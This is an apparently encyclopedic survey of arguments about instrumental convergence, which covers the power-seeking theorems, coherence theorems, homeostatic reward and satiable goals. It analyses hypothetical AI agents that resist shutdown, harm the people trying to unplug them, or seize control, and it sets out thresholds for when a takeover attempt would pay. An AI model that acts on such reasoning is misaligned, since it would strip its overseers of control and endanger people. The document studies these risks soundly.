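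Bostrom accepts that an agent may not find it worthwhile to gather resources if it lacks the technology to do so easily, or if equally powerful rivals have already taken them. He is mainly concerned with a superintelligence that has no serious rivals. Such an agent could colonize much of the observable universe by launching one successful self-copying space probe, so even a small benefit might outweigh the cost. Gallow replies that a cost is just something an agent doesn't want, and that we cannot assume costs are low for a mind whose desires are unknown to us. This is correct, but an agent that cares only about chess has no obvious reason to mind launching a probe.

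Gallow then tests the thesis mathematically. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices she is more likely to make than if she chose at random. He finds that she is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve her desires, and choices that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. The biases he finds may be slight, because he counts an option as favoured if it has more than an equal share of the probability. With a hundred options, a probability of 2% would count.

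But random desires are a strange standard, because in Gallow's model, how much Sia likes one possible world is independent of how much she likes any other. She might love a world with a million paperclips and hate one with a million and one. Agents with anything we would normally call a goal value similar outcomes similarly, and resources could be more widely useful to them.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, responds to Gallow without relying on random goals. If a goal takes time to achieve, an agent that is shut down too early will achieve less of it. This is true of both the chess robot and the machine fetching milk. But Clark concedes that this shows only the direction of the incentive, not its size, so we cannot predict that the agent will act on it.

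### Coherence theorems and the case for a utility function

In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of his conference presentation, Omohundro (2009) uses an argument from economics to explain why we should expect a capable agent to resemble a maximizer. Suppose you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If each trip costs $100 and you always move to the city you prefer, after three trips you will be back where you started and $300 poorer, and a rival could take that money by selling you the tickets.

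Omohundro argues that competition in markets and in evolution tends to remove such weaknesses, but only after somebody has started to exploit them. An AI that could modify itself would look for every weakness in advance, and would have a reason to fix each one unless the fix took too many resources. He thinks the result would be an agent that maximizes expected utility.

The underlying mathematics is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which requires an agent's preferences to meet four consistency conditions:

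- **Completeness.** For any two options, the agent prefers one of them or regards them as exactly equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might yield A to an otherwise identical gamble that might yield B.

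Writers on AI risk call certain results "coherence theorems". These results are supposed to show that an agent is open to exploitation unless it satisfies conditions like these. If they do show this, an agent that nobody can exploit would behave as if it had a utility function.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that no theorem establishes this, and that the weak point is the assumption that an agent's preferences are complete. Suppose an agent has no preference between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea, and still has none when $10 is added to the mountain trip. If it had valued the two trips exactly equally, it would now prefer the mountains, so its preferences are incomplete. Such an agent might swap the mountains plus $10 for the sea, and then swap the sea for the mountains without the $10, losing $10 for nothing. But it can easily avoid this by never accepting an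 option that is worse than one it has already given up. It can therefore avoid this kind of exploitation without complete preferences, and so without a utility function.

Thornley has also proposed giving artificial agents incomplete preferences so that they will not resist shutdown. Clark accepts that the argument would not apply to such an agent at all. Omohundro's point about self-modification doesn't change this, because an agent that already avoids sure losses has no weakness to fix. Bostrom similarly concedes that an agent that doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers, or never bets, would lose little by keeping some inconsistent beliefs.

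Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues instead that even if a capable agent must have a utility function, we can predict almost nothing about what it will do from that fact alone. A robot that does nothing but twitch maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to any history of the world in which it twitches in exactly that way and 0 to every other history. To predict that an agent will seek resources, we have to assume that its utility depends on something like chess victories or paperclips.

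There are practical reasons to make that assumption. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks people will probably choose to build agents that pursue goals in the world, because such agents could do valuable work. The theorem doesn't imply this forecast. Tarsney also doubts that optimization must produce expected utility maximizers, although he assumes one for his own proofs.

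### The power-seeking theorems

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to give instrumental convergence a firmer basis. They modeled the world as a set of states and actions that move the agent between them. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the most reward possible. They asked which actions would be optimal for most reward functions.

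Imagine a robot at a fork in a corridor. One way leads to permanent shutdown. The other leads to a hallway with three rooms, and the robot can stay in any of them forever. It maximizes its average reward over the long run, so only where it ends up matters. Suppose shutdown and the three rooms are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points in some order. There are 24 possible orders. In six of them, shutdown is worth 4 points, and the robot should shut down. In the other 18, one of the rooms is worth the most, so the robot should avoid shutdown. That is three-quarters of the cases, and with 99 rooms it would be 99%. The robot has no special aversion to shutdown, but it should usually avoid it because most of the possible endings are rooms.

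Turner and colleagues reach the general result in the same way. They take any reward function and consider every version made by shuffling its rewards among the states. Under certain conditions, keeping more options open is optimal for at least half of these versions. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later raised the figure for avoiding shutdown to at least three-quarters in the first paper's small example environment. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, dying immediately would be optimal for perhaps only one reward function in a million.

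Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward an agent could get from then on by acting optimally, averaged over the reward functions it might have. If each ending is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, the best available ending is worth 1/2 on average when there is one, 2/3 when there are two and 3/4 when there are three. So in the example, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and the hallway 3/4.

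Seeking power in this sense is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. With random rewards, the action that leads to more power is optimal only a third of the time, because it is usually a detour.

The theorems depend on several conditions:

- There is a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
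- The agent follows an optimal policy.
- The environment is symmetrical in the right way. If we relabel the states, the larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one.
- For the result about shutdown, the agent maximizes its average reward over the long run. An agent that cared only about its next step would gain nothing from the rooms beyond the hallway.

Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Real agents rarely have full information, and the policies they learn are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli partly address this by extending the results to more kinds of decision-makers, including some that are far from optimal. According to Clark, later work by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár covers goals that an agent learns in training, but it too relies on mathematical argument rather than experiment.

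### What counting reward functions can tell us

Thorstad objects to the counting itself. Suppose we replace shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the robot only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are still three rooms, the robot should enter Dreamland under 97% of the ways to assign 100 different rewards to these states. If the counting argument worked, we could make dangerous machines harmless by telling them about Dreamland.

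The natural reply is that a sensible agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with this, but points out that it means giving up on counting states. If 97 ways of counting sheep should count as one, we need a reason to treat the three rooms as three. A defender can say that life outside Dreamland offers a greater variety of outcomes that an agent might care about. That is plausible, but it is a claim about which goals agents are likely to have, and it does not follow from the theorems.

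His other objection is that we can learn little about a particular agent by shuffling its rewards. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped these numbers he would be a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. If we added blackmail and murder to the list, most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal, but adding them would not make him any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, a machine that has learned its values from a reasonable training process is not a random draw from all the permutations of those values.

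Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They say their result describes what to expect "in the absence of prior information", and they acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems are therefore a poor guide to how often trained machines will avoid shutdown, and are most useful for rebutting the idea that only a machine with humanlike ambition would do so.

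Tarsney offers a partial defence of convergence against Gallow and earlier work by Thorstad. He shows that power, on several definitions, is a convergent instrumental goal for an agent that maximizes expected utility in any finite series of choices, when its utilities are drawn at random without favouring any outcome. He also proves that we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, if two options lead to entirely different outcomes, neither necessarily gives the agent more power in general. Convergence is more useful for predicting what an agent will do if it has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which is the situation that worried Bostrom.

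### From seeking power to harming people

Bostrom gives two reasons to expect an agent that seeks power to come into conflict with people, though it could leave them alone. Humans might be a threat to the agent, and our bodies and surroundings are physical resources. In Omohundro's example, if the roboticist keeps trying to unplug the chess robot, the robot has a reason to stop her permanently.

The power-seeking theorems do not settle this step. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they say they do not yet formally understand when or why. By power they mean being well placed to achieve one's goals, and Thorstad says that a machine that wants to save the whales would want that too. He also cites Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could reduce a machine's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact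 with.

Thorstad objects more broadly that the argument requires agents to pursue power until they permanently disempower humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that they will want some power. He finds money useful and hopes to receive his salary every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about countries. A state may seek power without trying to destroy its competitors, because it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them.

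Omohundro would agree with much of this. He thought the chess robot would kill because "nothing in the simple chess utility function gives a negative weight to murder". He therefore recommended giving machines cooperative goals, backed by laws and enforcement. He and Thorstad disagree about how likely a machine is to lack such goals if nobody takes special care.

Thorstad's example also shows less about the benefits of having many goals than it might seem. The content of his other goals, rather than their number, keeps him from robbing the bank. Someone with a dozen expensive hobbies and no concern for other people also has many goals, but would have more reason to rob it.

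### Where the argument relies on a single or open-ended goal

Most steps of the argument require neither a single goal nor an open-ended one.

| Step | Does it require a single goal? | Does it require an open-ended goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence can go with almost any goal | No | No |
| Survival is useful | No | No, but the goal must take time to achieve |
| More resources are always useful | No | Usually, though there are possible exceptions |
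| Coherent agents have a utility function | No, since one function can weigh several goals | No, since utilities can have an upper limit |
| Optimal policies keep options open | No, since many states can earn reward | No, since each state has a fixed reward |
| The agent harms people | No, but it must give too little weight to their welfare | No, though such a goal could make conflict more likely |

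The chess robot resists learning to care about checkers because it values only chess, but a robot that valued both games would have the same kind of reason to resist a change that made it stop caring about either one. The example can therefore make having a single goal seem more important than it is. In his talk, Omohundro assumed that realistic machines would have conflicting goals, and he introduced the utility function as a way to weigh them against each other.

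Whether a goal is open-ended matters most for how far an agent will expand. The chess robot can always win another game, so it never has enough computers. It is less clear why an agent would keep expanding after it had achieved everything it wanted. Bostrom thought it still might, if acquiring more resources had no downside. For example, an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use the extra resources to keep recounting them.

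More recent versions of the argument predict a machine with many goals instead of one simple goal. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect training to give AI systems many strange preferences that nobody intended, much as evolution, which favoured ancestors who found enough energy to survive, left us with a taste for sweeteners that contain no energy. This makes their AI resemble an animal, and it might be able to satisfy some of its goals fully. Yudkowsky and Soares don't find this reassuring. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, on the book's website, argues that an AI with some satisfied preferences is still unsatisfied if it has others that are not.

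## Whether an agent with many needs is still a maximizer

An agent with many preferences can still be a maximizer if it combines them into one score and picks the action with the highest expected score. Keramati and Gutkin describe animals this way, although their theory starts from bodily needs. Researchers call the theory homeostatic reinforcement learning because the animal learns by trial and error and its reward is the reduction of a drive. Critics reply that some needs are limits an animal must respect, and that no single score can represent them.

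### Drive as a distance

The theory treats the body's state and its set point as two points in a space, and the drive, D, as the distance between them. One outcome can move the body along several dimensions at once. A bowl of soup, for example, supplies energy, water and warmth. The full formula for the drive is:

D = (d₁ⁿ + d₂ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here d₁ is the first quantity's distance from its target, d₂ is the second's, and so on. The modeller chooses n and m to fit the animal's behaviour.

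Keramati and Gutkin say that if m and n are both 1, the drive is the Euclidean distance, the length of a straight line between the two points. This is a slip, because with those values the formula adds up the separate distances. The straight-line distance requires m and n to be 2. For an animal that lacks 3 units of food and 4 of water, the sum is 7 but the straight-line distance is 5. The two are equal only when at most one quantity is off target. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) use the straight-line version in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*.

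The slip doesn't invalidate the theory's main proof, which works for any measure of drive, but the choice of measure affects how needs compete. Suppose a meal removes the whole food deficit of 3. If we use the straight-line distance, the meal is worth 3 to an animal that isn't thirsty. To an animal with a water deficit of 4 it is worth 1, because the drive falls from 5 to 4. If we add the deficits instead, the meal is worth 3 to both animals. Real needs do interfere with one another. Hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. Keramati and Gutkin make n larger than m and m larger than 1 to capture such effects.

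### Why maximizing reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin's proof that maximizing discounted reward also minimizes discounted deviations from the set point needs only some rearranging. Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. The total is then:

total reward = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

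D₁ appears twice, once subtracted in full and once added back at the slightly lower weight γ. The same happens to every later drive, so we can collect the terms:

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal cannot change D₀, its starting deviation. The long bracket is the discounted sum of its later deviations. Since 1 − γ is positive, reducing this sum increases the total reward.

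Without discounting, γ is 1, so the factor 1 − γ is zero and the deviations along the way don't affect the total. Suppose one animal goes from a drive of 40 to 10 and then to 0, while another goes from 40 up to 90 and then to 0. Both earn a total of 40, although the second may have come close to death. If γ is 0.9, the first animal earns 30 + 0.9 × 10 = 39 and the second earns −50 + 0.9 × 90 = 31.

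Keramati and Gutkin compare this to an hour's walk over hilly ground between fixed drop-off and pick-up points. Each step down is a reward and each step up is a punishment. If all steps count equally, the total reward depends only on the heights of the two points. If early steps count for more, the best plan is to go down at once, stay in the valley as long as possible, and climb to the pick-up point at the last moment.

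Their proof covers only routes that end at the set point. Metoyer (2026) writes out the sum for other endings in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, and the equivalence is no longer exact for these. Earlier deviations are multiplied by 1 − γ but the last one is not, so when γ is 0.9, the last deviation counts ten times as much relative to earlier ones as it would in a plain sum of discounted deviations. An agent that knows when its reward will stop therefore has an extra reason to end in good condition. Laurencon and colleagues proved the equivalence for an agent that acts continuously and without end, provided that its bodily quantities stay within bounds.

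So the organism in this theory is a maximizer. But the algebra doesn't depend on what D measures. If D is minus the number of paperclips in the world, each new paperclip reduces D by 1, and the same rearrangement applies. A bodily drive differs in having a lowest possible value, zero, while minus the number of paperclips has no lowest value.

### A worked example and a cap on total reward

An animal has a food deficit of 6 and a water deficit of 2. Its drive is the sum of the squared deficits (n = 2 and m = 1 in the formula). Each meal adds 2 units of food, and each drink adds 2 units of water.

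| Step | Food deficit | Water deficit | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 2 | 36 + 4 = 40 | |
| First meal | 4 | 2 | 16 + 4 = 20 | 20 |
| Second meal | 2 | 2 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 12 |
| Third meal | 0 | 2 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 4 |
| Drink | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Fourth meal | surplus of 2 | 0 | 4 + 0 = 4 | −4 |

At the start, a meal is worth 20 and a drink is worth 4, so the animal eats. After two meals they are worth the same, and after three the animal prefers to drink. It is reducing a single number throughout, though to an observer it seems to switch goals.

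The animal also avoids risk. If it can choose at the start between one certain meal and a coin toss for two meals or none, it takes the certain meal, which is worth 20. The toss is worth 32 or nothing, which averages 16. For a machine with a reward of 1 per paperclip, one certain paperclip and a coin toss for two or none are worth the same.

The rewards from the three meals and the drink add up to 40, which was the drive at the start, and no sequence of actions could earn more. If we add up the rewards without discounting, each intermediate drive cancels:

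(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) = D₀ − D₃

The sum of the rewards telescopes, so the total is the first drive minus the last, however many steps there are. The last drive cannot be below zero, so the total cannot exceed the first drive. Discounting does not raise this limit, because it subtracts a share of the deviations along the way. With a reward of 1 per paperclip, the total also depends only on the first and last number of paperclips, but the last number has no upper limit.

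The cap holds even if needs grow back. Metoyer gave artificial agents three needs that each started at 0.5 and could rise at every step. With squared needs, the initial drive was 0.75, and no agent could gain more than that in total from relief, because a returning need counts as a punishment. If our animal's food deficit climbs back to 6 overnight, it loses 36, and the next day's three meals only make up the loss. Even if it eats every day for years, its total never passes 40.

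An agent with a set point still has to keep eating. Laurencon and colleagues criticize the original theory because its internal state stays fixed unless the agent acts, so the agent could reach its set point once and then do nothing forever. In their version, the body keeps changing by itself, so the agent has to keep acting even though its reward is capped.

Small changes to the reward can remove the cap. A designer might reward relief from hunger without penalizing its return, and the agent could then collect unlimited reward by repeatedly getting hungry and eating. Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus for very tasty food to explain overeating. If each meal in our example carried a bonus of 5, the fourth meal would be worth 1 instead of −4, so the animal would eat it. It would refuse a fifth, which would be worth −12 without the bonus and −7 with it. The animal can still be full at any one time,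 but over its lifetime it collects the bonus every time it eats. Even with the cap in place, an agent may tamper with its own needs, as Metoyer's agents did.

A cap on the total score does not always make a goal satiable. Suppose a machine scores 1 − 1/(n + 1) for making n paperclips. It scores 0.5 for one paperclip and 0.99 for 99. Each additional paperclip raises the score, but the score never reaches 1.

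### Needs as limits

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that we can think of every goal or purpose as maximizing the expected total of a single reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out when this is true. An agent's preferences must meet the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) and a fifth condition about time. Adding the same experience before two possible futures must not reverse which one the agent prefers, and may only shrink the difference between them by the discount factor.

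In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that their field takes three assumptions too much for granted, one of which is the reward hypothesis. They want to abandon the other two, a focus on environments at the expense of agents and the view of learning as a search for a final solution. They ask only that researchers recognize the limits of the reward hypothesis. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley also argue for keeping several objectives separate, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum.

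In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) apply the criticism to living things. They concede that having many drives does not by itself rule out maximizing, since a formula like Keramati and Gutkin's combines them into one number. But they argue that bodily quantities have lethal limits, which make a drive a requirement to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximize. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a "survival budget".

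Suppose a safe patch yields 2 units of food a day with no risk, and a risky patch yields 10 units with a 10% risk of death. An animal wants as much food as possible on average but will not accept an average risk above 5%. If it must always use the same patch, it has to pick the safe one. If it can toss a coin each morning, it gets 6 units on average at a risk of exactly 5%, and it prefers this to either patch alone. An agent that maximizes expected reward can never strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its options, because the expected reward of the toss is halfway between theirs.

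The animal's preferences break the independence condition. It prefers the safe patch to the risky one, but it prefers a coin toss between the two to getting the safe patch for certain. Its preferences also break continuity. Given this ranking, continuity requires some blend of the coin toss and the risky patch to be exactly as good as the safe patch. But adding any further chance of the risky patch to the coin toss pushes the risk above 5% and makes the blend unacceptable. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example with two actions. The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári raised the same difficulty earlier in a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020).

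Replacing the limit with a fixed penalty for each percentage point of risk would not give the animal a reason to choose the mixture that meets its limit. If each point subtracts 0.8 units of food, the risky patch is worth 10 − 8 = 2, the same as the safe one, and so is every mixture of the two. With a larger penalty the animal would always choose the safe patch, and with a smaller one it would always choose the risky patch.

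Hamidi and Deacon are therefore right that one expected reward cannot represent this goal, but it is less clear that animals have such goals. The difficulty comes from the limit on average risk, and lethal bodily states alone do not create it. If an animal dies whenever its temperature passes 45 degrees, we can represent this by giving death a very low score. The animal will then accept a small risk of death for a large enough gain. The bumblebees that put up with more heat when the alternative was weaker sugar behaved as if they were weighing harm against food rather than keeping harm below a fixed limit, although the experiment did not test this.

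### Incomparable goals

A reward function also requires the agent to be able to compare any two things. Abel and colleagues doubt that we can always do this, and give the examples of comparing happiness with justice, or a walk on the beach with breakfast. An agent that has no view about which of two things is better, like the agent that could not rank the mountains and the sea, has incomplete preferences, and no single reward function represents those preferences.

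Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution produces incomparable results of this kind, since nothing determines whether grass or a grasshopper is the better organism. Even if they are right, a particular grasshopper may still be able to compare eating with hiding. If pleasure is a common currency, as Cabanac proposed, an animal can compare all the needs it feels. People's considered values are a more convincing example of incompleteness than animals' bodily needs.

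### What a richer description of the state can absorb

Some goals can't be represented by a single reward simply because our description of the agent's situation leaves something out. Suppose a person wants a different dinner each night. We cannot assign a fixed reward to pasta, because its value depends on what the person ate yesterday. If we add yesterday's dinner to the description, we can assign a fixed reward to each pairing of yesterday's dinner with tonight's. Bowling and colleagues analyse a goal with this structure and find that it violates only their condition about time.

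Goals about how often something happens are harder to express as rewards. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a fixed reward for each state and action cannot express some goals that depend on how often the agent visits each state. For example, a guard robot might need to divide its time equally between two rooms. If it earns more reward in one room, it stays there, and if it earns the same in both, every way of dividing its time earns the same total. If the robot keeps track of its time in each room, it can be rewarded for being in the room where it has spent less time.

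In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) make this kind of memory systematic by adding to the state a running total, the "stock", of what the agent has accumulated. To make an agent collect exactly three apples, they start the stock at −3, add 1 for each apple, and reward the agent for bringing the stock closer to zero, so the third apple earns a point and a fourth would lose one. This is drive reduction with a set point of three apples, and they note that their general method for turning such goals into rewards yields the reward that Keramati and Gutkin had designed.

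The recipe also handles many limits. If the designer penalizes the agent only for falling short of a requirement, a well-fed agent has no reason to make itself hungry again. Our forager could keep count of its days and use the risky patch on no more than half of them. But this limits what the animal actually does, while the original limit applied to its average risk across everything that might happen. Keeping count replaces the original limit with one on actual behavior, but doesn't show that the two were the same goal.

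Shifting set points are easier to accommodate. Keramati and Gutkin list the fixed set point as a limitation of their theory, and suggest that a set point that adapts to experience could help to explain drug tolerance. Suppose a fever raises the target temperature from 37 to 39 degrees. If the state includes the infection and the drive is simply the distance from the target, a body at 37 degrees now has a drive of 2, and warming to 39 earns a reward of 2. Total reward is still capped if the agent also loses 2 when the target moves. A moving target can still prevent satisfaction. A trader who always wants 10% more money than she has will never have enough, even though she is aiming at a definite sum at every moment.

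Adding memory does not make incomplete preferences complete. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) allows preferences to depend on the past, but its axioms still require a complete ranking of the options at each time. Reward functions also cannot express some attitudes to risk, even with the stock included. Ávila Pires and colleagues give the example of an agent for which any chance of a negative total is equally unacceptable, so that a 1% chance is as bad as certainty. This goal would be of little use as a guide to survival, because an animal that always faces some chance of starvation would have no reason to prefer one option to another.

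Putting more into the state also has drawbacks. If preferences meet the first four conditions, Bowling and colleagues can always define the reward as the change in utility from the latest experience, but that reward may depend on the agent's entire history, and a real agent may be unable to compute it. Such a detailed description also lets us predict very little, as with Shah's robot that maximizes utility by twitching. Calling an organism a maximizer is informative when the state is small and the reward is simple, as in the food-and-water example.

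### Four features that can occur separately

Bostrom's paperclip machine has one goal, the goal is open-ended, the machine maximizes, and its goal extends across space and into the distant future. An agent can have any one of these features without the other three.

| Agent | Number of goals | Kind of goal | How it chooses | Reach of its concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip machine | One | Open-ended | Maximizes | All of space, far future |
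| Room heater | **One** | Satiable | Accepts anything near 20 degrees | One room, now |
| Market trader | Two: money and praise | **Open-ended** | Accepts any good enough plan | One stall, today |
| Hungry, thirsty animal | Two: food and water | Satiable | **Maximizes** immediate relief | Its own body, next step |
| Seed bank | Two: healthy seeds and accurate records | Satiable | Accepts any good enough plan | **Vaults worldwide, a thousand years** |

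The trader would always like more money and more praise, but she stops looking for a better plan for the day once she has a decent one. The seed bank's managers could say exactly what would satisfy them, although it would take a thousand years to find out whether they had succeeded. Keeping every room on Earth at 20 degrees would also be a satiable goal for a machine, although the machine would have to act all over the world to meet it.

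An agent can also look further ahead while its needs stay the same. With γ at 0, the animal in the table considers only the next moment's relief. With γ at 0.9, relief ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as relief now, and with γ at 0.99 it counts for about 90%. An animal that looks ahead has a reason to act before it lacks anything. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which rats received a warning signal each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent that maximized discounted drive reduction learned to do the same.

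## Whether satiable goals weaken the incentive to seek power

Some researchers hope that an AI system with satiable goals would be safer than one with open-ended goals, because its goals would at some point be met. Critics reply that a very capable system would find other goals to pursue, or would never be certain that it had met its original ones.

### The case for goals like an animal's needs

The AI safety researcher Roland Pihlakas argued for homeostatic goals in 2025. He proposes giving an AI several objectives, each with a target value, and penalizing it for the square of its distance from each target. Too much of something counts against the agent, as does too little, which is also how bodily drives work. Pihlakas considers this approach much stricter than asking an agent not to try too hard.

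Pihlakas expects satiable goals to limit the stakes. An agent that wants 100 paperclips and has 90 has a penalty of 100, the square of its shortfall. Nine more paperclips reduce the penalty to 1, so the last one can gain the agent only 1 more point, however many resources it uses to get it. Pihlakas also expects the agent to rest once it has its paperclips and its other objectives are near their targets, rather than search the universe for improvements.

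The objectives also limit one another. Suppose an agent has three of them and can either miss each target by 2 or hit two targets exactly and miss the third by 6. The errors add up to 6 in both cases, but the penalty is 3 × 2² = 12 for the first option and 6² = 36 for the second, so the agent prefers the balanced result. Pihlakas would include objectives about leaving the surroundings undisturbed and keeping people's options open, which would penalize drastic ways of pursuing the others.

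Finally, he expects such an agent to be easier to interrupt and correct. An agent that already has what it needs seems to have less to lose from being switched off than the paperclip machine, which would lose future paperclips.

Pihlakas thinks homeostasis is necessary for safety but does not claim it is sufficient. He accepts that some instrumental goals, such as saving money or guarding against future risks, could remain open-ended, and he wants these to have diminishing returns. He would apply this even to safety rules, because an AI with a strict rule against causing harm might otherwise use all its resources to verify that it had never caused any.

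### What an agent gains by seizing control

A limit on what an agent can gain makes people safer only if the agent can get most of that gain without seizing control. Suppose an agent values getting everything it wants at 1 and a failed attempt to seize control at 0. If it is 95% sure that people will give it everything it wants if it cooperates, cooperating is worth 0.95. The value of trying to seize control equals the chance of success, so an agent that maximizes expected value will try only if that chance is above 95%.

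If people meet the agent's needs only in part, so that cooperating is worth 0.3, the threshold drops to 30%, even though the agent's goals are just as satiable as before.

We can also give the agent an open-ended drive that it can serve only by taking control. If the drive makes success worth 2 and leaves the value of cooperating at 0.95, the threshold falls to 0.95 / 2 = 47.5%. In general, the threshold is the value of cooperating divided by the value of success.

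| Value of cooperating | Value of success | The agent seizes control if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 95% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 30% |
| 0.95 | 2 | 47.5% |
| 0.95 | 100 | 0.95% |

Satiable goals help by keeping the number in the second column low, but they don't affect the first column, which depends on how people treat the agent and whether it trusts them.

### One preference that nothing satisfies

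Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the second column would stay low. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on their book's website, they point out that a person's desire for oxygen is satiable. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but nobody keeps stockpiling oxygen canisters at home. The desire to make the world better is much harder to satisfy, and a person with both desires is insatiable overall. Similarly, an AI might meet nearly all its goals with the output of one nuclear power plant and still want the rest of the universe for the last goal.

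They add that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one will be hard to satisfy. If an agent had ten goals, each with an independent 90% chance of being satiable, the chance that all ten were satiable would be only about 35%. This complicates Pihlakas's argument, because having many needs, which is supposed to restrain the agent, also makes it more likely to have an open-ended one.

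The argument correctly describes what the agent would prefer if it could get resources without effort or risk. How much it would risk for them depends on how strong the leftover desire is. If an open-ended drive raises the value of success from 1 to 1.01, the threshold falls only from 95% to about 94%. Any drawback to acting would raise the threshold again. But Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a superintelligence that could take control with little effort and almost no risk of failure, so its chance of success would exceed either threshold. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how powerful the agent is.

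Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI could be a disaster for humanity even if all its goals were satiable. It might need a whole solar system to be satisfied, and it would start by using up the Earth. It might also see people as a threat, since people who have built one superintelligence could build a rival. They compare this with chimpanzees, which are endangered because humans want land and wood, even though hardly anyone wants to exterminate them. To be safe, then, a goal has to be modest as well as satiable, and the agent needs some reason to leave people what they need.

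### Agents that are never certain or never secure

Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI that wanted only to paint a particular car red could still spend extra energy making sure the car was red. Similarly, Bostrom's agent with exactly 32 paperclips keeps recounting them.

A small penalty for effort can stop the repeated checking. Suppose the agent values a red car at 1, is 99.9% sure that the car is red, and could become 99.99% sure by checking again. Another check is worth 0.0009, so the agent stops if each check carries a penalty of 0.001. This works only while the penalty exceeds the value of the check, and a more capable agent may find ways to check with less effort.

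Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine an agent that wants to defend something until the end of time, and so would prefer to turn all available matter into defences in case distant aliens arrive millions of years from now. Discounting the future weakens this motive. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, an event a thousand years away counts for about 0.004% as much as the same event today. But a discounting agent may still want to seize something it could use tomorrow.

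Developers may be able to encourage short horizons through training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes "myopic" training, which never adjusts a system in response to outcomes beyond a fixed time limit. In experiments with language models by Farquhar and colleagues, a version of this method prevented some multi-step strategies for cheating the scoring system.

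A designer can also confine a goal to a task. Pihlakas argues that whoever orders the 100 paperclips will presumably take them away to use, so the agent has no need to build walls around them. Thornley makes a related point about goals that an agent can "bank". An agent that wants to create paperclips banks its success by creating them, because nothing later can change the fact that it did. Even an agent that wants paperclips to exist in the year 3000 could try to bank this, for example by launching some into space.

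Bodily needs recur, so they are harder to satisfy permanently. An agent that must keep its battery charged indefinitely has a lasting reason to guard its power supply, which is the kind of motive Yudkowsky and Soares describe. In this respect, a one-off task is safer than homeostasis, although both are satiable.

### Lazy agents and their helpers

In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that making an AI lazy would not reliably make it safe. They ask us to imagine a very lazy person who sees a way to create a servant who will do all the work. They conclude that "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium", since a lazy AI would have no objection to building a hard-working one or removing its own laziness.

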